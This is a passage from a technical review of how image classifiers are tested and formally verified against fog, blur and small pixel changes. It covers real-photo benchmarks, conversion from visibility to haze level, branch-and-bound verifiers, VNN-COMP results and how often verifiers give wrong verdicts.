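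Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used these photographs to test whether results on simulated corruptions improve predictions based on clean accuracy. They predicted the accuracy of 44 classifiers in the milder real conditions, defined as those in which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. Predictions from clean accuracy alone were off by an average of 4.87 points for the screen photographs and 6.62 points for the others, which the researchers describe as photographs of prints. Adding each model's results on simulated corruptions, including its confidence, reduced the average errors to 2.69 and 3.03 points.

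This result is more favourable to simulation than that of Taori and colleagues. The most likely reason is that poor exposure and sensor noise resemble the corruptions, whereas ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtler ways. However, Wei and colleagues fitted their predictions to other models' results on real photographs, so buyers still need some real photographs to use the method.

Simulation can also help decide which real photographs to take. Wei and colleagues took every image that a model labelled correctly when clean and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct class under 18 simulated conditions. The 20% of images with the lowest averages accounted for 67% of the failures in real photographs taken in mild screen conditions and 45% in mild print conditions. Choosing 20% of images by the model's confidence on the clean version captured 58% and 36%. The ranking was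 hardly better than chance in the most extreme print conditions. Some of those photographs may be unrecognisable, and the planned human check of the photographs has not been done yet.

### Traffic signs

CURE-TSR, a dataset of more than two million traffic-sign images, contains no real bad weather to compare with the simulated kind. Its name stands for "Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition", but "real" refers only to the underlying video, which was filmed on Belgian streets, and "unreal" refers to scenes from a game engine. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used video-editing software to add rain, snow, haze and other effects to both.

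It is still informative about which effects do most damage on real street footage. Temel and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean images and tested them on 3,334 signs under 12 effects, each at five levels:

- Errors in video compression, which shift parts of the picture, cut accuracy by at least 30% at the lowest level and at least 46% at the highest.
- Lens blur, Gaussian blur and overexposure cut it by at least 27% at severe levels.
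- Severe loss of colour cut it by at least 10% for the methods that use colour or edge directions, and hardly affected those that use only brightness.
- Darkening cost a few percent at most.

Darkening had so little effect because the classifiers' preprocessing evens out brightness. Real night conditions are harsher. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) presents more than 11,000 night-time images from India, with glare and motion blur, and reports that models trained only on daytime signs performed much worse on them. Adding night photographs to the training data recovered the loss. The comparison with CURE-TSR is loose because the signs and models differ, but the result is consistent with the low correlation (0.270) between simulated brightness and real night. Darkened daytime pictures are therefore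 not acceptable evidence of how a classifier will perform in night driving.

### Conditions that change together

A real photograph can combine headlight glare on a wet road with noise from a sensor working at its limit. The main reason to collect such photographs is that nobody has to know the right formula for simulating each effect or the order in which to apply them. However, the photographs are hard to interpret because the effects occur together.

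*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the share of signs that one system missed on real roads:

| Condition | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0.72% |
| Day | 0.67% |
| Clear weather | 0.52% |
| Moderate rain | 0.34% |
| Heavy snow | 0.27% |
| Night | 0.17% |

The researchers attribute the better sign-reading results in heavy snow to slower driving. Vehicles slow down in bad weather and at night, so the camera records more frames of each sign and the system has more chances to find it. The results fairly describe the whole system in use, but they can't be used to rank image classifiers by their tolerance of snow. Place and scene can be similarly misleading, for instance if most of the fog pictures come from one valley with few signs. Dünkel and colleagues point out that the labelled conditions in such collections are generally hard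 to separate.

Datasets also contain few examples of rare conditions. The traffic-sign set just described has 176,238 clear-weather sequences and treats thunderstorms and hail as rare events. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Foggy Driving, a real fog dataset, has 101 images. If a model scores 90% accuracy on 101 images, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between models that a buyer would want to detect.

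Testers also cannot control the density of real fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, lists the fog in three real datasets (ACDC, DENSE and Foggy Driving) as uncalibrated. If a model fails on those pictures, a tester cannot tell at what density it began to fail. For that reason, *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses simulated fog at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m.

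### From visibility to a haze level

Visibility is also the quantity that connects DeepCert's haze levels to a weather report. In the standard model of light in fog, a share t of an object's light reaches a camera at distance d:

t = exp(−β·d)

β is the rate at which the fog removes light from the beam. The fog also scatters light towards the camera, which fills in the missing share, 1 − t, with the fog's colour. DeepCert's haze formula is the case in which everything in the picture is at the same distance from the camera, with ε = 1 − t.

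Meteorologists define visibility V (strictly, the meteorological optical range) as the distance over which t falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, β is about 3/V, and

ε = 1 − exp(−3d/V)

For a sign 50 m away in visibility of 200 m, ε = 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 0.53. If visibility improves to 1,000 m, ε drops to 0.14. The same fog gives a different ε for every distance:

| Visibility | Sign at 20 m | Sign at 50 m | Sign at 100 m |
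|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 200 m | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 100 m | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 50 m | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

This conversion expresses the speed-sign results in metres. Model 3B starts to outperform model 3A at an ε of about 0.7, which corresponds to a sign at 40% of the visibility distance. If the system has to read signs from 50 m, 3A is the better choice until visibility falls to about 125 m.

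The conversion also shows that the benchmarks cover different ranges of ε. *FogDrive* lists the three fog levels in the simulated dataset Foggy Cityscapes as visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m. For a sign 50 m away, these correspond to ε values of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.63, all below the point where the two models' ranking reverses. The visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 m mentioned above correspond to 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99, all above that point.

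Real fog breaks several of the assumptions. It comes in patches, so β varies along the line of sight. The background behind a sign is farther away, so it fades more than the sign. A distant sign is also smaller in the picture, but the haze level does not account for this. At night, headlamps and street lights make the fog bright in some places and dark in others, so there is no single haze colour. The fog's brightness is uncertain even by day. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) reports that earlier work typically used values from 0.7 to 1 to make foggy pictures. Light that scatters several times blurs edges and puts halos round lamps, and droplets on the lens add more blur. In thin haze, the particles can be small enough to scatter blue light more than red, but DeepCert applies the same ε to all three colours.

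The largest error may come from how cameras store brightness rather than from the fog. The exponential law applies to amounts of light, but image files usually store brightness on a compressed scale, roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. For a black digit (0) on a light background (0.8) in white fog with ε = 0.53, DeepCert's formula leaves a difference of 0.38 between digit and background. Converting the stored values to light, adding the fog and converting back leaves only 0.16, about what the formula would give at ε = 0.8. Judged by contrast alone, model 3B would then overtake 3A for a sign 50 m away at a visibility of roughly 300 m instead of 125 m.

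An engineer can avoid much of this uncertainty by photographing a black-and-white target at the working distance, in clear air and again in fog, with the same exposure. Dividing the contrast in the fog photograph's stored pixel values by the contrast in the clear-air photograph's gives an estimate of 1 − ε for that camera.

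## Proofs against small pixel changes

Tests with photographs and simulations cover a finite number of altered images, but a norm-bounded perturbation allows infinitely many. A complete verifier analyses the whole box of allowed images at once. Checking them one by one would be infeasible even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image had only two settings, because the number of combinations would have 925 digits.

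### How a complete verifier works

The method relies on the network's ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If every unit's sum keeps the same sign throughout the box, the network is linear there and its minimum is easy to find. Undecided units, whose sum is positive for some allowed images and negative for others, make the problem harder.

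For one image and one ε, the verifier typically proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the problem. Each pixel may lie anywhere between x − ε and x + ε (and between 0 and 1), and the network becomes a set of equations. For every wrong class, the verifier asks whether the margin, the correct class's score minus the wrong one's, can fall to zero or below. Ten classes give nine margins.
2. Calculate a lower bound for each margin over the whole box. If all the bounds are positive, the model is robust for this image, and the verifier stops with a proof.
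3. Otherwise, search the box for a wrong label. If the search finds one, stop with a counterexample.
4. If neither step settles the matter, pick an undecided unit and split the problem into two cases, one in which its sum is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. The unit is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each case.
5. Stop with a proof when every case has positive bounds, or without a verdict when time or memory runs out.

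This procedure is called branch and bound. In the worst case, every split doubles the number of cases, so 30 undecided units could produce about a billion cases. Good bounds settle most cases before they need further splitting.

A classifier with two pixels, two ReLU units and two classes is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.1)

margin = h₁ − 4·h₂

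For the image (0.6, 0.4), the two sums are 0.5 and −0.1. The second unit outputs zero, the margin is 0.5 and the label is correct.

At ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The first sum ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so that unit is always on. The second ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so that unit can be on or off. The crudest bound combines the worst value of each unit, 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it neither proves robustness nor shows a failure. No single image produces both worst values, because h₁ is smallest when both pixels are dark and h₂ is largest when x₁ is dark and x₂ is bright.

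Splitting on the second unit settles the question:

- If its sum is at most zero, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
- If its sum is at least zero, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 − 4·(x₂ − x₁ + 0.1) = 5x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.9, which is at least 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so the classifier is robust for this image up to ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the formula in the second case falls to −0.7 at the image (0.4, 0.6), so that image is a counterexample. Between these two levels, the smallest margin is 0.9 − 8ε, so the critical ε is 0.1125. The crude bound, 0.9 − 10ε, is positive only below ε = 0.09, so a verifier that used it and never split would report a safe level of 0.09, which is valid but too low.

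Modern tools use better bounds so that they need fewer splits. When the sum is between −0.3 and 0.1, h₂ never rises above the straight line joining the ends of its graph, which is 0.25 times the sum plus 0.075. Putting that line into the margin gives a lower bound of 2x₁ − 0.9, which is at least 0.1, without any split. With thousands of units, the gaps between such lines and the graphs add up, and splitting becomes necessary again. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound, run on graphics cards.

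The same small network shows why an attack cannot replace a proof. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works out which way to move each pixel to reduce the margin, takes a small step, moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), where the second unit is off, it darkens both pixels. At ε = 0.2 it ends at (0.4, 0.2), where the margin is still 0.1, and misses the counterexample at (0.4, 0.6). A different starting point could have led it there, so testers restart the attack many times. Each attempt takes little compute, so attacks are a quick way to find upper bounds on the critical ε. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps to screen images for one of the competition's benchmarks.

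### Finding the critical ε of every image

A verifier checks one ε at a time, so finding the critical ε takes repeated queries. Binary search is safer here than in DeepCert's haze search because a proof for one ε also holds for every smaller ε, and a counterexample for one ε is also a counterexample for every larger ε. In the haze search, it could miss a failure at a lower haze level.

Nobody can predict how long a query will take, and some never finish. Bosman and colleagues therefore use k-binary search, which runs k queries on the same image at once. In their main experiments, they chose among 200 levels from 0.001 to 0.399, ran two queries at a time and stopped any query after an hour.

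Two queries divide the remaining range into thirds, so the first pair would be at about 0.133 and 0.267. A counterexample at 0.133 also answers the query at 0.267, so the program cancels that query. Likewise, a proof at 0.267 would answer the query at 0.133. If one query finishes without answering the other, the program leaves the slower one running and starts a new one in the middle of the narrowed range.

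The search ends with a proof at one level and a counterexample at a higher one. The two levels are 0.002 apart if every query between them received an answer, but time-outs at every level from 0.023 to 0.039, for example, would widen the gap to 0.02.

The table gives the average cost per image on the training images of twelve digit classifiers.

| Queries at once (k) | Queries started | Processor time | Waiting time |
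|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 h | 2.7 h |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 h | 1.9 h |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 h | 1.5 h |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 h | 1.2 h |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 h | 1.6 h |

Running two queries at once cuts the waiting time by about a third but adds about a quarter to the processor time. This helps someone who is waiting for the result on one image. For a whole dataset, different images can keep all the processors busy, so ordinary binary search (k = 1) seems the better choice because it uses less processor time.

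### Twelve digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues applied the method to twelve conventionally trained networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and excluded those that a network misclassified, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. The searches took 8,132 processor-hours, or about three and a half per pair. At that rate, checking a single network on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would take one processor core four years. By comparison, DeepCert needs at most ten classifications per image.

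The bounds were tight except for the 61 pairs with failed queries mentioned in the first section. The average proven level on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks, so a typical digit withstood any pixel change of up to about 3% to 7% of the brightness scale.

For eleven of the twelve networks, the critical ε values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, many images have low critical ε values and a few have much higher ones. If this held generally, an engineer could verify a small sample of images and use it to estimate the full distribution.

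The evidence for a log-normal shape is weak. The statistical test measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical curves, and with only about 100 images it can miss a real difference. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 other training images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They blame the test, which they consider too strict for large samples and for values on a fixed grid. The grid may well be part of the reason, but a larger sample also makes real departures from the log-normal shape easier to detect.

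A sample of 100 images seems to be enough to estimate the average. For one network, the mean was 0.072 with the original 100 images and 0.067 with the other 400, and none of the five networks showed a significant difference between the two samples. A sample of 100 is much less informative about the most fragile images, which matter most for safety. If none of 100 randomly chosen images fails below some level, up to about 3% of all images could still fail below it, at 95% confidence.

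Small samples also affected two other findings. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the twelve networks, and suggested that training images are enough to assess a network. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues examined three of the networks with 1,000 training and 1,000 test images and found a significant difference for one, mnist-net, so test images are the safer choice.

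The other finding is the change of rank between mnist-net and a larger network, relu_4_1024, which the first section described. The larger sample gives a different picture of it:

| Robust accuracy | mnist-net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.012, about 100 images | 100% | 93% |
| Up to 0.012, about 1,000 images | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| Up to 0.04, about 100 images | 49% | 66% |
| Up to 0.04, about 1,000 images | 40.4% | 71.9% |

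With 1,000 images, the difference at 0.012 is small enough to be due to chance, while relu_4_1024's lead at 0.04 has grown to more than 31 points. But these figures again exclude the digits each network misreads before any pixels are changed, and clean accuracy is 99.6% for mnist-net and 94.1% for relu_4_1024. If misread digits count as failures, mnist-net leads by roughly 94% to 88% at 0.012 and relu_4_1024 leads by roughly 68% to 40% at 0.04. The better network then does depend on the level, so an engineer has to decide which level matters before choosing between them.

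Which digits are fragile also depends on the network. On test images, the rank correlation of critical ε values between two networks averaged 0.39 (1 would mean the same order), and between mnist-net and relu_4_1024 it was only 0.13. A few images known to be difficult for one model are therefore a poor test of another.

### Adversarial training and larger networks

Bosman and colleagues also measured the effect of two kinds of adversarial training. FGSM attacks each training image with a single gradient step, while PGD uses repeated steps. On test images, relu_4_1024's average proven level rose from 0.073 to 0.223 with FGSM and 0.290 with PGD. Its clean accuracy rose to 97.8% with FGSM but fell to 78.2% with PGD.

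These two retrained networks also change rank when attacked. At a pixel change of 0.2, the FGSM network kept the right label for 64.7% of images and the PGD network for 68.0%. At 0.3, the figures were 15.4% and 63.2%. The training settings probably explain much of this, since the FGSM training used changes of up to 0.2 and the PGD training up to 0.3.

Adversarial training also made the networks harder to verify. For the least accurate of the twelve digit classifiers, the number of time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and to 178 with PGD. Verification was even harder on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. For these, the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on graphics cards, using 100 randomly chosen test images and levels 1/255 (0.0039) apart. In the table, an "open gap" means that at least one query between the proven level and the counterexample failed.

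| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Images with an open gap | Images with no answer at any level | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, relu_4_1024, standard | 94.1% | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Digits, relu_4_1024, PGD | 78.2% | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, standard | 54.0% | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, PGD | 51.0% | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected, standard | 79.4% | 63% | 0% | 0.010 |
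| Traffic signs, fully connected, PGD | 67.3% | 85% | 0% | 0.029 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional, standard | 92.7% | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional, PGD | 79.3% | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

Gaps of this size can make a comparison impossible. For the fully connected traffic-sign network in the table, the average proven level is 0.007 with standard training and 0.015 with PGD. Adding the average gaps puts the true averages between 0.007 and 0.017 and between 0.015 and 0.044. The ranges overlap, so the proofs and counterexamples do not establish that PGD training helped. For a smaller traffic-sign network they do, because its ranges are 0.008 to 0.013 and 0.027 to 0.032. (Each average covers only the images that the network labels correctly, and the PGD networks label fewer of them correctly.)

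The convolutional networks would interest a buyer most because they have the best clean accuracy, but the verifier generally could not prove any robustness for them. The PGD-trained one correctly classified 63.7% of images under attack at 4/255, so its robust accuracy up to 4/255 lies between roughly zero and 64%, a range too wide for ranking models. The failed queries on the convolutional traffic-sign networks all ended in errors, not time-outs. They ran on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory, so the equipment may be part of the problem.

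A low proven level can thus mean that a model is fragile or only that it is hard to verify. Training can make a model easier to verify without making it much more robust. DiffAI, a training method that includes an approximation of the allowed box, cut the verification time for a small convolutional digit network from 537 to 160 hours and halved the average gap from 0.012 to 0.006. The network's average proven level rose only from 0.138 to 0.149. An engineer who compares models by verified robust accuracy should also look at the attack results, because verified accuracy alone favours models that are easy to verify.

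### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its queries. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track, solving 2,575 queries (1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples). NeuralSAT followed with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, among 13 tools.

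Some of the image benchmarks use far larger networks than the digit classifiers:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Values per image | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 minutes on average (2026) |

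A tool's score on these benchmarks does not show what share of a dataset it could verify. To make the task harder for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark's designers removed the images that a basic bound could verify immediately. For a benchmark with vision transformers, they also removed nearly all the images for which an attack succeeded. The traffic-sign benchmark has only three images per network, each at five levels, and some of the VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change. Each competition query also tests only one ε, whereas a robustness distribution needs about a dozen queries per image.

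Simple tools can already do a good deal. SuperSimple, which Kaulen built as a baseline for the 2026 competition, runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove robustness with linear bounds, and leaves the case undecided if both fail. It never splits the problem into subproblems, yet it came ninth of the 13 tools, ahead of some that do, partly because it entered every benchmark and several others did not. An engineer could run such a tool on the whole dataset first and use a slower verifier only for the images left undecided.

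Verifying several images together could also reduce the computation needed. Mini-batch verification, mentioned in the first section, attempts a single proof for a group of similar images, which covers all of them if it succeeds. Bosman and colleagues plan to reuse information from one image when searching for the critical ε of another, and Kaulen and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

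### Wrong verdicts

A proof can be wrong because the verifier has a bug or because computers round numbers. Rounding can also make the same network give slightly different scores on two machines, if they add up thousands of products in different orders. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that produced a wrong label on one machine and the right one on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only counterexamples that worked on the evaluation machine, then also accepting those that missed by no more than a millionth.

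| Tool | Wrong verdicts, strict rule | Wrong verdicts, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The counts include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but didn't supply one. SobolBox is a special case because it relies on sampling, and its developer describes its robustness claims as "high-confidence but unsound". For the other tools, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong verdicts rose. CORA's accepted proofs, for instance, fell from 926 to 908, so about 2% of them depended on a difference of a millionth.

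A score difference this small does not matter in practice by itself. But a search for the critical ε converges on the value where the margin reaches zero, which is where rounding is most likely to change the result.

In 2026, the organisers changed the rule so that the altered image must lie exactly inside the allowed box, and they now run it through the network with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that misses by up to 0.0001 in the output still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so borderline verdicts are now reproducible but not necessarily correct.

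The table probably understates the number of wrong proofs. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong verdict and gain 10 for a right one, but when the true answer is unknown, the organisers can reject a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, so any claimed proof for those problems indicates a bug in the tool. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic formulas with known solutions into networks.

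Whether a verifier can be trusted matters more as verifiers become quicker to write. Two researchers wrote Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. Its placing is good evidence that it solves many problems, but weaker evidence that all its proofs are correct. Kaulen and colleagues say that verifiers should, as a long-term goal, output full proofs that a separate, simpler program could check. Until then, an engineer can run a second, independently written verifier on the most important images, and can require a margin above a small positive number instead of zero. The engineer should also run every counterexample through the software that the finished system will use.

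### Changes that no camera would produce

A common objection to these proofs is that the box lets every pixel change independently of its neighbours, whereas fog, blur and a dirty lens alter neighbouring pixels together. A typical counterexample is a faint speckle arranged to push the scores in the wrong direction. A verifier may therefore report a failure that will never occur in use, which for the operator is a false alarm.

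At high values of ε, the box also contains images that no expert would blame the classifier for getting wrong. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every box at ε = 0.5 includes the same uniform grey picture. Any label a model gives that picture is wrong for every original image of another class, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At ε = 0.4, near the top of the range that Bosman and colleagues searched, black ink and white paper can become two greys only 0.2 apart, so failing to read the digit is hardly a defect.

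The objection that speckle is unrealistic applies to counterexamples but not to proofs, because a proof for the whole box also covers every realistic change inside it. Haze of density t moves a pixel by at most t, so a proof up to ε covers haze of any colour up to density ε. However, the proven levels are so low that this is of little use. The best average for a traffic-sign network was 0.027. By the visibility formula in the previous section, that corresponds to reading a sign 50 m away when visibility is about 5.5 km, which is practically clear air. The proof is more useful against small errors in the sensor or in image processing, as it covers any that move no pixel by more than about 7 of the 255 brightness steps. If an attacker might alter the image file itself, speckle is a realistic threat and the objection fails.

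An expert can also look at each counterexample and dismiss the absurd ones, but this takes time and does not prove that the box contains no realistic failure. Proving that requires giving the verifier a set that contains only the changes of interest, such as all densities of haze up to a limit.

The objection matters most when an engineer uses pixel boxes to rank models. Adversarial training protects a network against the same small pixel changes that the verifier checks, so it can raise a model's rank without making it any better in fog. This is consistent with Taori and colleagues' finding of a near-zero correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on new photographs. If a camera's main problem is the weather, a higher critical ε for pixel changes is therefore not a good reason to accept lower clean accuracy.

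## Proofs against haze, blur and camera movement

A verifier can check a set of images altered only by haze if it can handle the form of the haze formula. Paterson and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier for networks built from ReLU units and similar parts. They extended it so that a query can include a formula for the altered image instead of a separate range for every pixel.

### Haze as a single unknown

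For one image, one model and a maximum density p, the query has four conditions:

1. ε lies between 0 and p.
2. Every value in the altered image equals (1 − ε)·x + ε·C, the haze formula.
3. The scores are the ones that the model computes for the altered image.
4. At least one wrong class scores as high as the correct class, or higher.

Marabou looks for a solution to all four at once. A solution is a counterexample, a density at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If there is no solution, the model is locally robust for this image up to p.

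The haze formula can also be written as x + ε·(C − x). Since x and C are known, every pixel value is a linear function of ε, such as 0.1 + 0.9ε for a dark pixel in white haze. All 3,072 values of a small colour image therefore depend on one unknown, whereas a pixel box has 3,072 unknowns.

This only works for a fixed haze colour, because ε·C would otherwise be a product of two unknowns. Grey haze allows a simple workaround, which Paterson and colleagues did not use. If C can be anything from 0.7 to 1, the altered value is (1 − ε)·x + c, where c lies between 0.7ε and ε. This is linear in the two unknowns, ε and c, and would cover the range of fog brightness that earlier simulations typically used.

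As ε grows, the image moves along a straight line towards the solid haze colour, so the weighted sum in each first-layer unit is linear in ε and changes sign at most once. Units in later layers can switch on and off several times. Between switches the whole network is linear, so the margin is made up of straight segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds all the segments exactly, including for networks with convolutional and pooling layers. The margin can rise as well as fall as ε grows, so a label can turn wrong, recover and turn wrong again.

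### A failure that testing misses

Suppose that for one image the margin in haze is

m(ε) = 0.2 − 4·ReLU(ε − 0.05) + 8·ReLU(ε − 0.15) − 8·ReLU(ε − 0.30),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each ReLU term bends the line at one point:

| Haze level ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

The label is wrong between 0.10 and 0.20, and again above 0.40. The critical ε is therefore 0.10.

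DeepCert's formal mode uses the same binary search as its test mode, but each step covers all densities from zero to the halfway level instead of that level alone. On this example the two searches part after the first round:

| Round | Level tested | Label | Range verified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 to 0.5 | counterexample |
| 2 | 0.25 | right | 0 to 0.25 | counterexample |
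| 3 | 0.375 | right | 0 to 0.125 | counterexample |
| 4 | 0.4375 | wrong | 0 to 0.0625 | proof |
| 5 | 0.4063 | wrong | 0 to 0.0938 | proof |

After nine rounds, the test search ends between 0.398 and 0.400, and the formal search between 0.100 and 0.102. The test search gave the wrong result at 0.25 in round 2, as it did for the CIFAR-10 truck in the first section.

Testing at levels less than 0.1 apart would have caught this failure, because at least one level would have fallen inside the gap. Twenty tests at steps of 0.05 would also have caught the error on the truck, which the network mislabelled at 0.1 and 0.15. Twenty extra classifications per image take very little compute, so there is a good case for adding them to every binary search, although the tests could still miss a narrower gap.

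### How often proof and test disagreed

Paterson and colleagues ran both modes on their two small speed-sign networks, 1A and 1B, using the first 30 correctly classified test images of the 70 km/h sign. For each image and model, the proof and the test gave the same haze threshold. The researchers warn that this may not hold for the rest of the test set. Thirty images of one sign are also a narrow sample.

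Repeating the comparison with 30 CIFAR-10 images and the small networks 4A and 4B gave similar results, except for model 4A on sample 14, a truck, where the proof gave 0.0723 and the test gave 0.365. For an object 50 m away, the visibility formula converts 0.0723 to a visibility of about 2 km and 0.365 to about 330 m. An engineer relying on the test would have expected failures only in real fog, but the network already failed in a light mist.

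So testing usually found the right threshold. An occasional error like the truck's probably matters little when comparing average robustness over a dataset, but it matters a great deal when claiming that a particular image is safe up to some density. These proofs also cover only the small ReLU networks; the convolutional networks were tested but not verified.

### Pixel robustness and haze robustness compared

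For the same 30 speed-sign images, Paterson and colleagues also used the verifier to find the smallest pixel change that causes an error. They published six examples:

| Image | Pixel change, 1A | Pixel change, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
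| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On images 4 and 52, model 1B withstands larger pixel changes, but model 1A withstands more haze. These results come from the paper's table. The paper's text reverses them, describing 1A as more robust to pixel changes and 1B as more robust to haze. In both versions, the two measures rank the models differently. On the other four images, the models tie on pixel changes, but 1A withstands more haze on two and 1B on two.

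The ties may not be exact. The pixel values are all small multiples of 0.002, roughly the width at which DeepCert's search stops, so two models that both score 0.002 could differ severalfold. Because the examples were selected, they show that the rankings can conflict but not how often.

The difference in scale matters at least as much to someone planning to use proofs. On image 47, model 1A fails at a pixel change of 0.006 and at a haze level of 0.592. A proof covering pixel changes up to just below 0.006 would guarantee the label of a sign 50 m away only when visibility is about 25 km or more. A proof covering haze levels up to just below 0.592 would guarantee it in visibility as low as about 170 m.

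However, the haze proof covers only the uniform, single-colour haze that the formula describes, so the earlier cautions about real fog and stored brightness values apply to it too.

### Blur and camera shake

Paterson and colleagues proved robustness only for haze, and tested it for contrast and blur. Their contrast formula divides by 1 − ε, so it is not linear in ε. If the unknown is instead s = 1/(1 − ε), the altered value before clipping is 0.5 + s·(x − 0.5), which is linear in s. Two ReLU units per value can reproduce the clipping, so an engineer could verify contrast with a query much like the one for haze.

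Blur is more difficult. As a Gaussian blur widens, its weights change at different rates, and no single substitution makes them all linear. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, avoid the problem by fading in a blur of fixed width instead of widening it. A kernel is the small grid of weights that defines a blur. They let every weight move in a straight line from the kernel that leaves the image unchanged, at strength z = 0, to the full blur at z = 1. The result is equivalent to

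x′ = (1 − z)·x + z·(fully blurred x).

The blur formula has the same form as the haze formula, with the blurred picture in place of the haze colour. For example, if the camera shakes along a diagonal and the kernel is three pixels wide, a single white pixel on black becomes three pixels of brightness 1/3 at full strength (z = 1). At z = 0.6, the centre pixel has brightness 0.6 and its two diagonal neighbours have 0.2 each.

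This convenience makes the simulated blur somewhat less realistic. Weaker shake in a real camera leaves a shorter streak, whereas a lower z leaves a sharp picture with a faint streak of the same length over it. Brückner and Lomuscio partly make up for this by checking kernels of four widths (3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels), each in a separate run.

The check adds one layer in front of the network. This layer takes z as its only input and produces the blurred image. The verifier, Venus, then splits the range of z into shorter intervals until it can decide whether the network is robust on each one. Splitting works well here because z is the only unknown, but it would be impractical with 3,072 unknowns.

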